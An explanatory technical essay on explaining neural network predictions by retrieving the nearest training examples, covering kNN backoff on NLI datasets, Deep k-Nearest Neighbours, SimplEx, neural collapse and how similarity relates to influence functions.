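# Explaining Neural Network Predictions with the Nearest Training Examples, and Whether This Reveals Spurious Associations

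## Background: representations, nearest neighbours and spurious associations

Nearest-neighbour explanation uses training examples to explain a neural network's predictions. A trained network turns every input into a list of numbers, or vector. To understand a prediction, a person can look up the training examples whose vectors are closest to the input's vector. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, describe a network that mistakes a handwritten 6 for a 0. The nearest training images are labelled 0 but look like 6s, which is a plausible explanation for the mistake. Researchers also use this method to check whether a network has learned a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the task the data was meant to teach.

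### From an input to a vector to a prediction

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) gives the standard description of a neural network classifier as a chain of functions called layers. Each layer transforms the previous layer's output using adjustable numbers called weights. The vector of activations that a layer produces for an input is the input's representation at that layer. In a network that recognises objects, early representations typically encode shapes and colours, and later ones encode parts of objects.

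Training starts from random weights. The network processes an example with a known label, a loss function measures the error, and the training algorithm adjusts each weight to reduce it. After many repetitions, the weights are fixed and the network uses them to make predictions. The training examples affect these predictions only through their combined effect on the weights, so it is hard to trace a prediction back to particular examples.

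The last step, from vector to probabilities, is simple. Write $h$ for the final representation. The network computes one score per class, $z = Wh + b$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ a vector of constants, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts the first class.

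Two inputs are close at a given layer when the distance between their representations is small. The usual measure is straight-line (Euclidean) distance, $\lVert h - h' \rVert$, though some methods use the dot product or the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The k training examples closest to an input are its k nearest neighbours, or kNN.

If two inputs have nearly identical final-layer vectors $h$ and $h'$, they receive nearly identical scores, because their scores differ by exactly $W(h - h')$. But two inputs can also receive the same scores when their vectors are far apart, if the vectors differ only in directions that $W$ maps to zero. The distance also does not show why two inputs are close. Two sentences might be neighbours because they mean similar things, concern the same topic, or both contain the word "not".

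### Explanation by similar cases

Training data attribution traces a prediction to the training examples held responsible for it. The more familiar feature attribution highlights the parts of the input that mattered most, such as particular words. Training data attribution returns whole training examples, so the reader has to work out what in them mattered, as Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*.

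In the strict sense used here, a training example's responsibility for a prediction is its influence, meaning how much the prediction or its loss would change if the example had been left out of training or given a different weight. Nearest neighbours may be influential in this sense, but whether they are is an empirical question.

Explaining a model's predictions with similar training examples predates modern deep learning. In *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) proposed using a trained model as a distance metric over its own training set, for use in medicine. Their network predicted deaths from pneumonia. According to Keane and Kenny, the method computed the Euclidean distance between a new patient's hidden-layer vector and that of every training patient, then returned the most similar patients. The 1999 paper reported no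 user trials and no detailed results on how well the explanations worked.

A South Korean group including Shin and Park published a parallel proposal in the same year. They searched for nearest neighbours among the raw inputs rather than the hidden vectors, and weighted each input feature by its importance to the network. One of their importance measures was how much the network's output changed when a feature was set to zero, averaged over the training set.

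Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, wrote that showing only the nearest neighbour has shortcomings and that cases should be selected for their usefulness as explanations. Their Irish group had earlier experimented with cases that lie nearer the decision boundary than the input does. For example, to support a prediction that someone is over the legal alcohol limit, a case of someone who drank less and was still over it is more convincing than a nearly identical case. There was little evidence for a claim that advocates of the approach often make, that similar cases are natural explanations because experts themselves reason from precedent. Fewer than five of the papers that Keane and Kenny examined for their survey had tested this claim adequately on users.

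Papernot and McDaniel extended the lookup from one layer to every layer, and their method checks whether the neighbours' labels agree with the prediction. If many labels disagree, the training data gives the prediction little support, and the method gives it low credibility.

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, applied the approach to classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that developers first train on large amounts of text and then fine-tune (train further) on a specific task. BERT places a special marker at the start of each input. Rajani and colleagues represented each text by the last layer's vector for that marker, which they found worked better than averaging over all the words or using other layers. They drew on an earlier system that used nearest neighbours to help a language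 model predict the next word.

Their claims go further than those made in 1999. They describe the neighbours as the training examples responsible for a prediction, and report that inspecting the neighbours of misclassified inputs reveals shortcuts.

### Spurious associations and dataset artifacts

A network trained to predict labels will use any pattern that predicts them, and standard statistical learning theory has no term for a predictive pattern that a model ought not to use. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) borrow one from causal reasoning, calling a pattern spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. For example, seagulls tend to appear on beaches, so a beach in the background predicts "seagull", but the correct label would still be "seagull" if the bird were in a car park.

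Pezeshkpour and colleagues define a dataset artifact as a feature whose presence correlates with the label in the distribution that produced the training data, but not in an ideal distribution that represents the task itself. Nobody can sample from that ideal distribution, so calling a feature an artifact always involves a judgement about what the task is. For example, a rating such as "8/10" in a film review is good evidence of the reviewer's opinion, and it counts as an artifact only if we assume that the task is to infer sentiment from the prose.

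An artifact is a pattern in the data that a given model may or may not exploit. When a model has learned to use the pattern, this is called a "spurious association" (or "shortcut"). Counting words can show that a dataset contains an artifact, but showing that a model uses it requires evidence about the model. The most direct evidence comes from altering the feature and checking whether the prediction changes. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did this with 100 film reviews that all contained ratings. When they replaced each rating with ten minus its value, the model's prediction flipped for 34% of the reviews.

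### Natural language inference and its datasets

Rajani and colleagues ran their experiments on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which may or may not be true of the same scene.

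These sentences come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built from photo captions and described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. About 2,500 crowdworkers read captions without seeing the photos and wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption. They produced 570,152 pairs, 550,152 of them for training. Other workers rechecked about a tenth of the corpus, and in 6.8% of the rechecked pairs the majority chose a different label from the hypothesis writer's. Most training pairs were never rechecked, so some of the neighbours that a lookup retrieves will have doubtful labels.

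The crowdworkers' ways of writing hypotheses left patterns in the data. For example, they could quickly contradict a caption by negating something in it, or write a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose that the caption does not mention. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, called such patterns annotation artifacts and demonstrated them by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done no better than guessing. Kaushik and colleagues report that such classifiers reach about 69% accuracy on SNLI, compared with roughly 35% for always choosing the most common label. The problem remains when language models replace the crowdworkers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers that saw only the hypothesis also reached high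 accuracy on data from three large language models.

**Counterfactually augmented SNLI.** Kaushik and colleagues tried to break these patterns by asking crowdworkers to change a pair just enough to make a different label correct. For the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", one worker changed the hypothesis "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which changes the label from entailment to contradiction. Workers edited the hypothesis in one version of the task and the premise in the other, once for each of the two remaining labels, so every original pair gained four revisions. The training set has 1,666 originals and 6,664 revisions, 8,330 pairs in all.

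The revised premises are a severe test because they change the label while the hypothesis stays the same. A hypothesis-only classifier with 69% accuracy on SNLI scored 15.4% on them, far below chance. Its prediction doesn't depend on the premise, so it gets both revisions wrong when it gets the original right, and exactly one of the two right when it gets the original wrong. If it gets 31% of the originals wrong, it should score half of that, 15.5%, on the revisions.

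BERT receives the premise as input, but after fine-tuning on the 1,666 original pairs, its accuracy was 72.2% on SNLI and only 39.7% on the revised premises. Adding the revisions to the training data raised accuracy on the revised premises to 64.6%, compared with 44.6% for the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. The ordinary pairs gave higher accuracy on SNLI itself, 77.8% compared with 73.5%.

*Adversarial NLI* (ANLI; Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) collected examples by having people try to fool a model. Each writer received a passage and a target label, then wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label. Writers had up to five attempts to make the model answer wrongly in the first round and up to ten in later rounds. Other people then verified the examples that had fooled the model. Each of the three rounds used a stronger model than the last, trained partly on data from earlier rounds.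 The final training set has 162,865 pairs, including examples the model got right, while the test sets contain only verified model errors.

That selection affects how ANLI scores should be interpreted. The first-round model gets 0% on its own test set by construction, and the models targeted in the second and third rounds scored 19.3% and 20.4% on theirs, where chance is 33%. These scores measure performance on cases chosen because they were hard. The models did much better on ordinary attempts, and verified errors fell from 18% of the examples in the first round to under 9% in the third.

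**HANS.** McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They started from three shortcuts and wrote sentences on which each one gives the wrong answer, whereas ANLI collects whatever fools a model, without a prior theory of why.

| Heuristic | Rule | Pair on which the rule wrongly gives "entailment" |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
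| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. For each one, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which it succeeds and five on which it fails, then generated 1,000 examples per template, 30,000 in total. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, in equal numbers. A model that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 50%, so accuracy on the non-entailment half is the figure to look at.

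McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, a crowdsourced NLI corpus that covers several genres. Its training set contains 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. All four models did well on MNLI's test set but mostly scored below 10% on the non-entailment half of HANS. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The models relied on the artifact to different degrees. SPINN, which reads each sentence as a parse tree, did markedly better on the subsequence and constituent cases than two other models with the same training data.

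### Two meanings of "adversarial"

ANLI and HANS are adversarial test sets, which contain natural or templated examples chosen because models that rely on shortcuts fail on them. In ANLI, the adversary is a human writer. HANS has no literal adversary because its templates were fixed in advance.

In a perturbation attack, the attacker takes an input that the network classifies correctly and makes a small, deliberate change that flips the prediction. For example, the attacker might alter the pixels of a panda photograph so slightly that a person still sees a panda. Papernot and McDaniel note that networks are robust to random changes to their inputs but not to deliberately chosen ones, because successive layers magnify the chosen change. The softmax probability is a poor warning sign of an attack, because networks often give the wrong class on the attacked input a higher probability than they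 gave the right class on the original.

A model could learn to tell subject from object and pass HANS, yet still be fooled by an attacker who searches for the right small edit. Success on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence about the other. Papernot and McDaniel tested their method against perturbation attacks. When Rajani and colleagues conclude that nearest neighbours make a model "more robust to adversarial inputs", they mean the inputs in ANLI and HANS.

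## How the nearest training examples are found and turned into a prediction

The method that Rajani and colleagues tested on SNLI, ANLI and HANS uses a trained network without changing its weights. It stores vectors for the training examples and takes a vote among those closest to the input's vector. The vote replaces the network's answer only when the network's confidence is low.

### From stored vectors to a vote

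The network first processes every training text $x^i$ once, and the program saves the last-layer vector for the marker at the start of the text:

$$h^i = f_\theta(x^i)$$

One pass through the training set is enough, because the weights $\theta$ no longer change.

The next step puts all the dimensions of these vectors on the same scale. For each dimension, the program computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training set, and then

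$$\tilde{h}^i = \frac{h^i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Without this step, a few dimensions with a large spread could decide which examples count as close. The drawback is that a dimension that barely affects the network's scores now counts as much as one that largely determines them.

The same network and normalisation turn a new input $x'$ into a vector $\tilde{h}'$. The program then finds the k training examples with the smallest squared distances, $d^i = \lVert \tilde{h}' - \tilde{h}^i \rVert^2$. It uses FAISS, a similarity-search library that stores vectors so that lookup is fast even for large training sets.

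Each retrieved example gets a weight that shrinks with its distance. If $K$ is the set of retrieved examples, the weight of example $i$ is

$$w^i = \frac{e^{-d^i/T}}{\sum_{j \in K} e^{-d^j/T}}$$

and every other training example has a weight of zero. This is the softmax function again, applied to negative distances, and the temperature $T$ controls how steeply the weights fall. The probability of a label is the total weight of the neighbours that carry it:

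$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x') = \sum_{i \in K,\; y^i = y} w^i$$

For example, suppose k is 3, T is 1, and the neighbours have squared distances of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 and the labels contradiction, contradiction and entailment. The weights are about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, so contradiction gets 0.88 and entailment 0.12. With T at 0.25, the closest example would have 88% of the weight. With T at 10, the weights would be almost equal and contradiction would get 0.69, close to the two thirds it would get with equal weights.

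Real distances are much larger than these. After normalisation, the squared distance between two random training examples averages about 2 per dimension, or roughly 1,500 for the 768 dimensions of BERT-base, so T has to suit that scale.

The weights depend only on the differences between the distances. If we add 100 to all three distances in the example, every term shrinks by the same factor, which cancels, so contradiction still gets 0.88. One label can therefore get most of the weight even when the input resembles nothing in the training data.

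### When the vote replaces the network's answer

The language-model system that Rajani and colleagues adapted mixes the neighbours' probabilities with the model's own for every word. They used a switch instead, called backoff. If $p_\theta$ is the network's probability and $\tau$ a threshold, the final answer is

$$y = \begin{cases} \arg\max p_\theta(y \mid x') & \text{if } \max p_\theta(y \mid x') > \tau \\ \arg\max p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

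For BERT on the original SNLI pairs, $\tau$ was 0.74. If BERT predicts entailment with probability 0.60 and the neighbours are the three above, the final answer is contradiction. If BERT's probability is 0.80, the final answer is entailment, regardless of the neighbours.

They tuned k on validation data for each dataset, and T and $\tau$ for each model as well. k was always less than 1% of the training set size.

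| Dataset | k | Threshold for BERT | Threshold for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, original pairs | 16 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| SNLI with counterfactual revisions | 16 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| ANLI | 64 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| HANS (models trained on ANLI) | 64 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

These thresholds greatly affect when the neighbours' vote replaces the network's answer. With three classes, the highest probability is always at least 0.33, so a threshold of 0.40 uses the vote only when the network is close to undecided. On ANLI, the vote replaces every answer with a probability of about 0.95 or less.

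The threshold affects how we should read the neighbours as an explanation. Above it, the network computes its answer without using the stored examples, and the input is compared with them only afterwards. Below it, the neighbours determine the answer, but a reader may not see all of them, because the votes used 16 or 64 neighbours and the examples that Rajani and colleagues printed usually showed only the closest four.

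The neighbour vote can differ from the network's answer because the two methods divide the same space differently. The network's last step is linear, so its boundaries between classes are flat, while those of a neighbour vote can bend around small groups of training examples. Rajani and colleagues argue that these finer boundaries help on difficult inputs, although the gains in accuracy were mostly small.

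### Neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel's Deep k-Nearest Neighbours (DkNN) finds neighbours at every layer of the network and uses them to determine the answer for every input.

The program stores each layer's output for every training example. For a new input, it finds the k training examples at each layer whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the input's vector. The networks' early layers have tens of thousands of activations, which makes an exact search slow, so the program uses locality-sensitive hashing. This sorts vectors into buckets so that similar vectors tend to share one, and the program compares the input only with the training examples in its buckets.

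The program then counts how many of the retrieved labels disagree with each possible answer. If $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of labels retrieved at layer $\lambda$, the nonconformity of input $x$ with label $j$ is

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \left| \{ i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \} \right|$$

Every layer counts equally in this sum, although neighbours in early layers tend to have more varied labels than neighbours in later ones.

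A raw count is hard to interpret, since 30 disagreeing labels might be normal for one dataset and unusual for another. DkNN therefore needs a calibration set, made up of labelled examples that played no part in training. The program computes the nonconformity of each calibration example with its true label. For a new input, it then finds the share of calibration examples whose nonconformity is at least as high as the input's:

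$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x, j)\}|}{|A|}$$

where $A$ is the list of calibration scores. The predicted label is the one with the largest $p_j$, and this largest value is the prediction's credibility. Its confidence is one minus the second-largest value.

Suppose a network has four layers and k is 75, so that each input has 300 retrieved labels. For one image, 270 of these labels are "6", 25 are "0" and 5 are other digits. Its nonconformity is 30 for "6" and 275 for "0". If 300 of 750 calibration images score 30 or more, and 3 score 275 or more, the values of $p_j$ are 0.4 and 0.004. The prediction is "6" with a confidence of 0.996 and a credibility of 0.4. No other digit is plausible, but 60% of the calibration images had better support for their labels than this image has for "6".

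Papernot and McDaniel chose k = 75 by grid search. They used 750 calibration images for MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and 850 for GTSRB (traffic signs). Replacing the network's answer with the neighbours' hardly changed accuracy on ordinary test images, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN, and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB.

Credibility is meant to be low for inputs that the training data doesn't cover. For images of letters, the MNIST network's average credibility was 6%, compared with an average softmax probability of 33%. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the figures were 9% and 31%. The SVHN network's figures were 15% and 52% for photographs of animals and vehicles, and 18% and 33% for rotated house numbers. The paper's list of contributions gives credibility on such inputs as "below 10%", which is true only of the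 MNIST network.

These comparisons make credibility look better than it may be in practice, because the two measures use different scales. On ordinary test images, the softmax probability was almost always above 0.8, while credibility was spread over the whole range. Credibility is a rank among the calibration examples, so some ordinary images will always have low values. A cut-off that catches most unfamiliar inputs will also catch some of these ordinary images.

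High credibility also helped find errors in the data. Papernot and McDaniel searched the MNIST and SVHN test sets for images where DkNN gave high credibility to a label other than the official one. The images they show are mislabelled or ambiguous, including a handwritten 4 labelled 9.

### Choices that change the neighbours

Both methods require choosing a layer, a measure of closeness and a value of k. Methods for text also need a way to reduce the vectors of many words to a single vector. These choices can change which examples a method returns even when the prediction stays the same.

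To compare layers, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, took 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, including CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. For each one, they found the nearest training image by cosine distance and checked whether its label matched the network's prediction.

| Layer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
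|---|---|---|
| First layer tested | 0.962 | 0.328 |
| After the last convolutional stage | 0.983 | 0.756 |
| Last layer tested | 0.998 | 0.881 |

The last layer was chosen because its neighbours reproduced the network's decisions best. On MNIST, the layers differ little by this measure, since even the first one gives 96% agreement. On CIFAR-10, almost 12% of the test images still had a nearest neighbour whose label differed from the network's prediction.

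Agreement between labels is a limited test of an explanation, because any training example from the predicted class passes it. Two layers could both have perfect agreement yet retrieve completely different examples. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) defines a measure, neighbourhood overlap, that would detect this. It is the share of an example's k nearest neighbours that two layers have in common, averaged over examples. If each layer returns 30 neighbours and 12 appear in both lists, the overlap for that example is 0.4.

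Rajani and colleagues chose the last-layer marker because it improved the classifier most. That is a reasonable way to choose a classifier, but the marker's neighbours may not be the most informative ones for a reader.

The measure of closeness can greatly affect which training examples count as nearest. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity give the same order when all vectors have the same length. For vectors of length one, for example, $\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a, b)$. The dot product can also rank a training example higher because its vector is longer. For an input at (1, 0), a training example at the same point has a dot product of 1, while an example at (3, 3) has a dot product of 3 and ranks first.

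Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared these measures in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, using tests that a sensible explanation should pass. One test checks whether the top training example belongs to the predicted class. For another, they randomly merged a dataset's original classes into two large ones, trained a network on the two new labels, and checked whether the top example came from the same original class as the input. A third compares the order of the training examples in a trained network with their order in a network with random weights. If the two orders are similar, the neighbours don't depend much on what the network learned.

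| Vectors compared | Measure | Same class | Same original class | Depends on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Euclidean | 0.615 | 0.644 | No |
| Last layer | Euclidean | 0.880 | 0.631 | Yes |
| Last layer | Cosine | 0.888 | 0.636 | Yes |
| Last layer | Dot product | 0.579 | 0.284 | No |
| All layers joined | Euclidean | 0.848 | 0.691 | No |
| All layers joined | Cosine | 0.871 | 0.738 | No |

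The last layer is much better than the raw input at finding an example of the right class, but no better at finding one of the right kind within that class. Joining all the layers helps find the right kind, but the resulting neighbours don't depend enough on training to pass the third test. The scores varied widely between experiments, with standard deviations mostly above 0.2 in the "same original class" column, so small differences there mean little.

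With k = 1, a single mislabelled example can decide the prediction. A large k includes examples that are not very similar to the input, although a low temperature gives the distant ones almost no weight.

*Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana, 2025) says that every existing method required people to choose both the layer and the metric by hand. Its alternative method adds a small patch to the input image and fine-tunes the network until it assigns the patched image to a new dummy class. The method then adds the patch to the training images and selects those that move most strongly towards the dummy class as neighbours. This requires separate fine-tuning for every input, and the neighbours it finds are those of a slightly altered network.

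### Neural collapse and the cost of using the last layer

The last layer reproduces the network's decisions well because training pulls the examples of each class together and pushes the classes apart. If this goes far enough, it removes the differences that make one member of a class a better explanation than another.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured neural collapse in three types of network on seven image datasets. Developers often continue training after the network classifies almost every training example correctly, because the loss can still fall. During this phase, the last-layer vectors of each class move towards their mean, and the variation within classes shrinks towards zero. The class means also become equally long and equally far apart. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between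 any two means approaches $-1/(C-1)$, so the means of three classes would sit at 120 degrees to each other. The network comes to pick the class whose mean is nearest to the example's last-layer vector.

Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse. If it were complete, all the training examples of a class would lie at the same point and so be equally far from any new input. A lookup would return arbitrary members of the predicted class, and their vote would repeat the prediction.

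Real networks don't reach that point, so the question is whether the small remaining differences mean anything. Write $\mu_c$ for the mean of a class, $\delta^i$ for a training example's deviation from it, and $r$ for the new input's deviation. The squared distance between them is

$$\lVert h' - h^i \rVert^2 = \lVert r \rVert^2 - 2\, r \cdot \delta^i + \lVert \delta^i \rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every member of the class. If the training examples lie very close to the mean and the new input lies further away, the last term is tiny and the middle term determines the order of the examples. The closest example is the one that deviates most from the mean in the input's direction. This is informative only if such deviations reflect the content of the inputs rather than noise left over from training.

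There is good evidence that they can reflect content. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five, for example by giving aeroplanes and dogs the same label. They trained a network on the five labels until its vectors had collapsed into five clusters. Within each cluster, a clustering algorithm could still separate the two original classes. A linear classifier trained on these reconstructed labels reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about the same as ordinary training with all ten labels achieves. The separation was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

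However, aeroplanes and dogs look very different, so the experiment doesn't show that finer differences are preserved, such as whether two hypotheses contradict their premises for the same reason. Hanawa and colleagues' results are another reason for caution. Their test merged classes in a similar way, and last-layer neighbours scored about 0.63, meaning that the single nearest example often came from the wrong original class.

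Even when the order is informative, it may be fragile. Ghosh and colleagues point out that if two training examples are almost equally far from an input, a tiny change to the input can swap their order. Collapse makes such near-ties common. It also makes the softmax weights within a class almost equal, unless T is very small.

Researchers disagree about whether new inputs also collapse. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found collapse on training data but not on test data for a standard network on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Galanti and colleagues that found collapse on test examples and even on new classes.

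It is also unclear how much of this applies to BERT. Papyan and colleagues trained image classifiers for 300 to 350 passes through the data, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for only a few. A short training run doesn't rule out the problem, because collapse can be partial and, according to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), begins before training error reaches zero. Measuring the variation within classes before the lookup would show how serious the problem is for a particular model.

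### Retrieving a mixture instead of the closest examples

Some variants return examples other than the closest ones. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) describes a method that prefers images typical of the predicted class. In a sample of 100 test images, its neighbours were at a typical distance of 6.87 from the input, compared with 4.92 for plain kNN.

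SimplEx, which Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, looks for a set of examples that together reproduce the input's vector. The user chooses a corpus of examples, which may or may not come from the training set. The program then finds weights $w^c$ that are not negative, add up to one, and minimise

$$r = \Big\lVert h - \sum_c w^c h^c \Big\rVert$$

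The minimum value of $r$ is the residual. Because the network's last step is linear, the weights that approximate the vector also approximate the class scores, and a small residual guarantees a small error in the scores, a guarantee that plain kNN lacks.

A one-dimensional case shows how SimplEx differs from averaging the nearest neighbours. Suppose that the input is at 0 and the corpus examples are at 1, 1.2 and −3. The two nearest neighbours, at 1 and 1.2, average 1.1, which is further from the input than the nearest neighbour alone. SimplEx can combine 75% of the example at 1 with 25% of the example at −3, which gives exactly 0. It uses the distant example because that example lies on the other side of the input.

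Crabbé and colleagues compared SimplEx with two kNN averages, one weighted equally and the other by inverse distance. They used a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, with a corpus of 100 patients, and a digit classifier with a corpus of 1,000 images. SimplEx reproduced the vectors and the scores almost perfectly with about five examples. The kNN averages improved at first as they included more neighbours, then became steadily worse as irrelevant examples were added.

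SimplEx had a built-in advantage in this comparison because it searches for the mixture with the smallest error, and every kNN average is one of the mixtures it can choose. We should therefore expect it to have a smaller error than kNN, so the useful findings are the size of the gap and the small number of examples SimplEx needs.

The residual can also show when a patient is unlike those in the corpus, which an ordinary neighbour vote does not. Crabbé and colleagues trained the cancer model on American patients, then mixed 100 American patients with 100 British patients, who were generally older and at earlier clinical stages. Ranking the 200 patients by their residual against an American corpus identified the British patients more reliably than the kNN averages did, but not perfectly, because some patients in the two groups were alike.

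A good reconstruction can still be an ambiguous explanation, because different mixtures may fit equally well. In the one-dimensional example, about 71% of the example at 1.2 and 29% of the example at −3 also gives 0. Crabbé and colleagues prove that the mixture is unique if no corpus vector can be built from the others with weights that add up to one. A corpus can meet this condition only if it has at most one more example than the vectors have dimensions. For BERT's base version, the limit would be 769 examples, fewer than half of the 1,666 pairs in the smallest SNLI training set that Rajani and colleagues used.

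## How similarity differs from influence on training

When a lookup returns a training example, it establishes only that the model represents the input like that example, at least for the chosen layer and measure of closeness. Rajani and colleagues make a causal claim, that the model makes its prediction because that example was in its training data.

An example's similarity to an input doesn't show that it influenced the network's prediction. A trained network can compute a representation for any text, including text it never trained on. A nearest-neighbour search over such texts would still return the closest ones, even though none of them could have affected the training. Conversely, a mislabelled or unusual training example can shift the weights and so change predictions for inputs that are not especially close to it.

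### What influence functions estimate

The direct way to test the causal claim is to remove one example, retrain the network and compare the predictions. Doing this for every example in the smallest SNLI training set would take 1,666 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided the retraining by adapting a method from statistics. It estimates how the loss on a test input $x'$ would change if a training example $x$ counted slightly more in training:

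$$\mathcal{I}(x, x') = -\nabla_\theta L(x', \hat\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(x, \hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained weights and $L$ for the loss. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- $\nabla_\theta L(x, \hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. If the example counted more, training would push the weights in the opposite direction.
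- $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Where the curve is sharp, the other training examples resist a change, so multiplying by the inverse $H^{-1}$ shrinks the movement. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the same push moves the weights 100 times further in the second direction.
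- $\nabla_\theta L(x', \hat\theta)$ is the gradient on the test input, which converts the movement of the weights into a change in the test loss.

A negative value means that giving the example more weight would lower the test loss. Removing an example from a training set of $n$ reduces its weight by $1/n$, so the estimated effect of removal on the test loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

The test loss depends on which label we give the test input. Deep learning papers that look for helpful and harmful examples often use the true label. To explain a prediction, however, we should use the label that the network predicted, as *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) does for text classifiers. Removing a supporting example should then lower the network's confidence in its prediction. The choice of label matters most for misclassified inputs, where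 the examples that support the prediction support the wrong label.

The derivation assumes that the trained weights minimise the training loss and that the loss is strictly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers, can meet these conditions. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on handwritten digits, took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified test image, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The estimated changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

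Koh and Liang also tested how well similarity alone approximates influence. Using a model that separates 1s from 7s, they compared the full influence formula with versions that left out some of its terms. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 counted as helpful for a test image of a 7. According to the full formula, many training 7s were harmful because they were so different from the test image, by the model's measure, that training on them made the model less likely to classify it as a 7. When Koh and Liang also dropped the training-loss term, the remaining scaled dot product was a poor guide to influence. It compared raw pixels, so a dot product of vectors from a trained network's last layer might do better.

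### Similarity as one factor of influence

For the last layer, we can calculate exactly where similarity enters. It helps to leave out the Hessian at first and consider a single training step. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from this step in their method, TracIn. A step on example $x$ moves the weights by $-\eta \nabla L(x)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To a first approximation, the loss on $x'$ then falls by

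$$\eta \, \nabla L(x) \cdot \nabla L(x')$$

The step makes the test label more likely if the dot product of the two gradients is positive, and less likely if it is negative. TracIn adds up these effects over all the steps that used $x$.

Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Write $e$ for the prediction error, which is the vector of probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The derivative of the loss with respect to the class scores is exactly $e$. Since the scores are $Wh + b$, the derivative with respect to the weight that connects dimension $d$ of the representation to class $j$ is $e_j h_d$. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore

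$$\sum_{j,d} (e_j h_d)(e'_j h'_d) = \Big(\sum_j e_j e'_j\Big)\Big(\sum_d h_d h'_d\Big) = (e \cdot e')\,(h \cdot h')$$

The first factor depends only on the errors. The second is the similarity between representations, measured by their dot product. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) shows that influence functions and TracIn both split into a similarity term and terms for the loss on each example, although the similarity term in influence functions includes the inverse Hessian.

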